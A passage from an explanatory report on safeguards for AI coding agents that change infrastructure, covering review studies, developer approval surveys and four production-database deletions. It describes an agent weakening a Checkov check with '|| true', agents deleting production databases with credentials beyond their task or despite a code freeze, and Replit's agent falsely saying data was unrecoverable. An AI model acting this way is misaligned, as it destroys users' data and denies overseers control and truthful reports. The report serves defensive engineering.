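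effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With that correlation, the effective number of judges stays below five however many a team adds. A second or third judge may be worth adding, but a tenth helps very little.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest test of using several independent reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair would have found about 64% if the two models' misses had been unrelated.

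The mixed pair may have done better because of GPT-5.4's ability rather than the mixture. On the 29 texts where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched the reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song's planted errors may also differ from the errors Claude would make itself, which matter most for a shared blind spot.

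*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on mistakes that models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and returned a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
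|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a model can repair its own errors. But it made Claude's drafts worse, fixing 3 programs and breaking 13. The reviewer's skill seems to matter more here than whether the reviewer and author are different models. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts a lot, but they ended up no better than Claude's own unreviewed drafts. A reviewer that could only comment would not have broken any programs directly, though its bad advice might have led the author to break them.

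Neither experiment tested Monperrus's rule that every reviewer must approve, and neither used infrastructure changes. Under that rule, any one reviewer can stop a bad change, but mistaken objections also hold up sound ones. If three reviewers each wrongly objected to 10% of sound changes, independently of one another, together they would hold up 27% of them, and people would have to sort out the disputes.

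The software that runs the reviewers can also fail. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to 20 development tasks. Eight reviews contained a point that a separate Claude model judged important. While testing their system, Xu and Chen found that an earlier version had accepted a clean verdict from a reviewer that had received only 1% of the material. Later versions still counted a review as complete when the reviewing program had crashed after giving its verdict. A team that relies on an agent's approval should therefore confirm that the agent received the whole change and finished normally.

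### Agents that edit their own checks

All these checks assume that the agent cannot change them. Suppose a pipeline runs Checkov on the Terraform files, the scan fails, and the agent has permission to edit the pipeline. It could repair the Terraform, or it could add two words to the end of the command:

```
- run: checkov -d terraform || true
```

The ending `|| true` makes the step count as a success whatever Checkov finds. GitHub normally runs the version of the pipeline in the pull request, so the weakened check applies immediately and the reviewer sees a green mark. The agent may have added `|| true` only because the failing step was keeping it from finishing the task.

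Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure. When an attacker edits a pipeline to run malicious commands, security specialists call it poisoned pipeline execution.

The usual remedy is to protect the paths where the checks are kept. On GitHub, a team lists the owners of each path in a file called CODEOWNERS:

```
/.github/    @example/platform-team
/terraform/  @example/platform-team
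/k8s/        @example/platform-team
```

The team then requires an owner's approval before merging any change to these paths and, as Soualhi and Suleiman recommend, turns off automatic merging for them. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent cannot escape the rule by removing an owner in the same pull request. The team should keep CODEOWNERS in a protected directory, such as `.github` here, or an agent could remove the owner in one pull request and edit the pipeline in the next.

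An agent can still weaken a check when only the pipeline is protected. The pipeline may call a script in an unprotected directory, or run tests that the agent can delete. Checkov also accepts a comment in a Terraform file that switches off a rule for one resource. Such comments are often legitimate, since some storage buckets are supposed to be public, but an owner should have to approve each one. A team can also keep its most important policies outside the repository, where the agent has no permission to edit them, and HashiCorp's hosted service allows this.

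Requiring approval for pull requests works only if the agent cannot approve them itself. The agent at Manji's startup could, because it was using Manji's account. An owner who lets an agent use their own account for everyday work should give it credentials that cannot approve pull requests.

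## Actions that never appear in the reviewed file

A pull request shows only what an agent did to the files. While it works, a coding agent also runs commands, and if it can use a credential for the company's cloud account, those commands can change real servers and databases. Suppose a developer asks for a new label in the Terraform files. While testing the edit, the agent concludes that an existing database is in the way and runs this:

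```
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier customers --skip-final-snapshot
```

AWS deletes the database, but the pull request contains only the new label, so even a very careful reviewer would approve it. The next Terraform plan would list the missing database as something to create, but the data would already be gone. Similarly, if the agent runs `terraform apply` before it opens the pull request, the reviewer is asked to approve changes that have already been made.

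An agent on a developer's computer usually runs with the developer's own access, so it can use any key or token that other tools have stored there, even if nobody gave it a credential.

The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the developer the command the agent wants to run and lets them approve or reject it. Developers can allow some commands permanently or turn the prompts off, so the protection depends on their settings and on how carefully they read the prompts.

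### How closely developers check commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants over five weeks in August and September 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. Participants could receive $6.

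The researchers threw out nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions. They first removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed an attention check, or had a similar problem, including five from self-identified bots. They then removed 251 people who finished in under 13 minutes, all from the social media group. Finally, they examined 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

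The survey asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a developer who reads every line of an agent's Terraform may still approve the commands the agent runs without checking them closely.

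People were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other secrets, though 21% often approved this without close review. They were least careful about access to the internet and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. The figure for changes to pipelines, infrastructure, databases and production settings was between the two.

The 56% of developers who inspected diffs were less likely to casually approve infrastructure changes, production changes and destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to approve actions carefully, though general care in reviewing code was not linked to care over commands.

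Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers who had heard of a problem may have been watching the agent's output instead, which 57% of the whole sample said they did.

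How much freedom people gave an agent also depended more on the person than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing, planning and security. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on permissions. Otherwise, the safety of a shared database may depend on the colleague who is least careful with permission prompts.

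Supervision was tiring, even though 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload. About 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have few records to check if something went missing.

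These figures are self-reports from volunteers, nearly two thirds of them in the United States, so they do not give rates for developers in general. The survey also had no question about which commands people had allowed in advance. Approving a command without close review is often sensible, since most commands only list files or run tests. The survey is good evidence that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits, but it doesn't show how often people approve a dangerous command.

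### Records of automatic approval

Usage records avoid the problems of memory and self-flattery. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with its agent, Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so more than 40% of the time. Some of this rise may be because people who dislike handing over control are less likely to keep using the product.

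Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly writing the wrong module, but it offers much less protection against a single command that deletes a database in seconds.

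Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of outlines of the agent's planned work. People may find it easier to judge a whole proposal than an isolated command, although they may also have rejected many outlines because they wanted a different feature. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed.

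A 97% approval rate would be fine if the other 3% included all the dangerous commands. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

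The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own customers' data might do better. The low stakes don't explain the decline over a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts and so account for more of the later responses.

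Anthropic's automatic checker, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it published to explain why automatic checking would replace most prompts by default from 14 August 2026. But the gap between the checker and the testers is very large, even if the testers were unusually careless. The checker still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its experiment suggests that people will need a better way to review those actions than a stream of prompts.

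### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It needed an access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored with it, using one request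 to Railway.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain itself will write a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The incident is better evidence that an agent can break a written rule, since its instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless asked and it ran one anyway.

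The deleted data was reportedly recovered, though Crane's post gives the impression that it was lost permanently. He published the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could find was three months old and his customers had no booking records for the people arriving to collect cars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and said Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of learning about the problem. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

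The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment in a project. He says this token had the broadest access available, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token.

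Railway is right that a narrower token would have reduced the risk. But the limits Abdelwahab lists for such tokens restrict where they work, not which operations they allow, so a token for managing the production project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's storage. Crane's complaint about the lack of a safety delay was also fair. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

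Reviewing files could not have prevented this deletion, because the agent did not need to change one. The agent sent its request straight to Railway, so there was also no plan for a reviewer to read. The deletion would have failed if the agent had not found a token with permission to delete.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, has taught Terraform, according to an interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the platform that held two and a half years of students' work.

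On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving another website to AWS. To save $5–10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He then let the agent run the plan and the apply. The errors built up in steps:

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create everything again.
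2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the apply, but Terraform had already made some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete them.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
4. The agent then said it would be "cleaner and simpler" to remove the duplicates with `terraform destroy`. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop it. Terraform destroyed everything in the state, including the database, the network and the load balancers.

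The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Grigorev upgraded to an AWS support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering one table with 1,943,200 rows among the data.

AWS confirmed that it had received a request to delete everything, and Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault". He blames himself for letting an agent run Terraform and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

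The configuration files described the infrastructure correctly, but Terraform was using the wrong state file, so reading the configuration would not have helped. Reading the plan would probably have prevented the loss, because it would have listed the production database among the resources to destroy. But according to Grigorev's timeline, the destructive command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for confirmation. Read-only AWS credentials would have stopped the agent earlier, at the first apply.

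Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every Terraform command himself. His case shows that expertise is not enough protection. He knew the tool well and spotted the first mistake, but late in the evening he accepted a reasonable-sounding explanation for the next one.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of AWS's billing service stopped working after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, the interruption lasted 13 hours, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

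Amazon's reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same could have happened with any tool or with a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

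The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but it denies that the AI was the cause, arguing that a correctly configured role would not have allowed the deletion. The outage may have required both the agent's choice and the excessive permissions. The accounts do conflict over a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

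According to Amazon's explanation, tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. Neither side has said whether the change involved a configuration file or a plan, so it is impossible to tell whether reading one would have helped. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, so a second person is now involved before the credential is used. Review of a pull request might have come too late.

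### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

The oldest of the four cases dates from July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, had spent nine days building a web app with the agent of Replit, which also hosted the app and its database. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted a database of executives' contact details.

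The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he first repeated this claim and then wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) and a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* both report that the data was recovered, but Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Fast Company credits Replit with it. A user who believed the agent might have stopped looking for a way to recover the data.

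Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, did not contest the main facts. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

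Checking the app's code would not have protected the live data, and the agent produced no plan that listed the deletion. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but it still had the access needed to make them. Masad's remedy removes that access, so an agent working on a test version cannot reach the live data.

### What limits on credentials can do

| Incident | Would reading the changed files have stopped it? | Would reading a plan? | Would withholding a credential? |
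|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | No, there was none | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | No | Probably | Yes |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by Amazon's account |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | No, there was none | Yes |

These cases strongly favour Moustakis's rule that the agent should have only read-only credentials. An agent without write access can still propose to delete a database, but it has to do so in a file, where someone can review the diff and the plan and object. How much this helps depends on how good the review is. The one-line encryption change that replaces a customer database would go through the same process, and a reviewer could still approve it.

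The limit has to cover every credential the agent can reach, not just the ones a team meant to give it. PocketOS never intended its agent to use the domain token. Running the agent on a separate machine or in a container without the developer's stored keys is safer than relying on the agent not to look for them. Abdelwahab describes another approach, in which the agent connects through the developer's browser login and gets a short-lived token for selected projects, with nothing saved on disk.

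Permission to grant permissions needs particular care, because an agent that can assign a role with full administrative control can get around nearly any other limit on what it may do. In an internal example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automatic checker blocked it.

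Read-only access is not enough for jobs that require changes to a running system. The agents in *InfraBench* could not have restored a damaged storage array without administrator rights. A team that wants this kind of help could issue a credential for one system, with a colleague's approval, and revoke it after an hour. Even a read-only credential may expose customer records or passwords, so it should cover only what the task requires.

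Where an agent has write access, the next best protection is to make its mistakes reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay does this for deleted volumes. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and now keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. He points out that a command can still remove the deletion protection, so it guards against accidents better than against an agent with full rights that keeps trying to finish a task.

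Developers seem to want limits of this kind. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people willing to give agents more freedom, and 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned tighter limits, a clearer view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo its actions. But only 53% of all respondents said they currently restricted their agents' access.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Four public disasters in ten months could mean that agents with production access pose a high risk, or a very low one given how many people use them. Determining which would require knowing how many sessions gave an agent such access and how many of those ended in damage, and neither number is public.

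The known cases are also a poor sample. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and most companies that lose a database would not want that attention. Small losses and quick recoveries rarely make the news. But counting reports would exaggerate the number of incidents, because a famous failure can generate several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists articles from The Verge, Engadget, Gizmodo and others about the same Kiro outage.

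Anthropic's usage data do not show how often coding agents take harmful actions that never appear in the reviewed file. In its study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken through its programming interface appeared irreversible, but that category includes sending an ordinary email to a customer. Anthropic later used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. The rate across all sessions must be much lower if the flagging works at all, but the published figures do not show how much lower.

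There is no human baseline either. Engineers deleted production databases by mistake long before they had agents, and Amazon may well be right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. A fair comparison would count serious losses per thousand hours of work with production credentials, for agents and for people. Companies could get the agents' figures from command logs, but most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues do not report keeping any.
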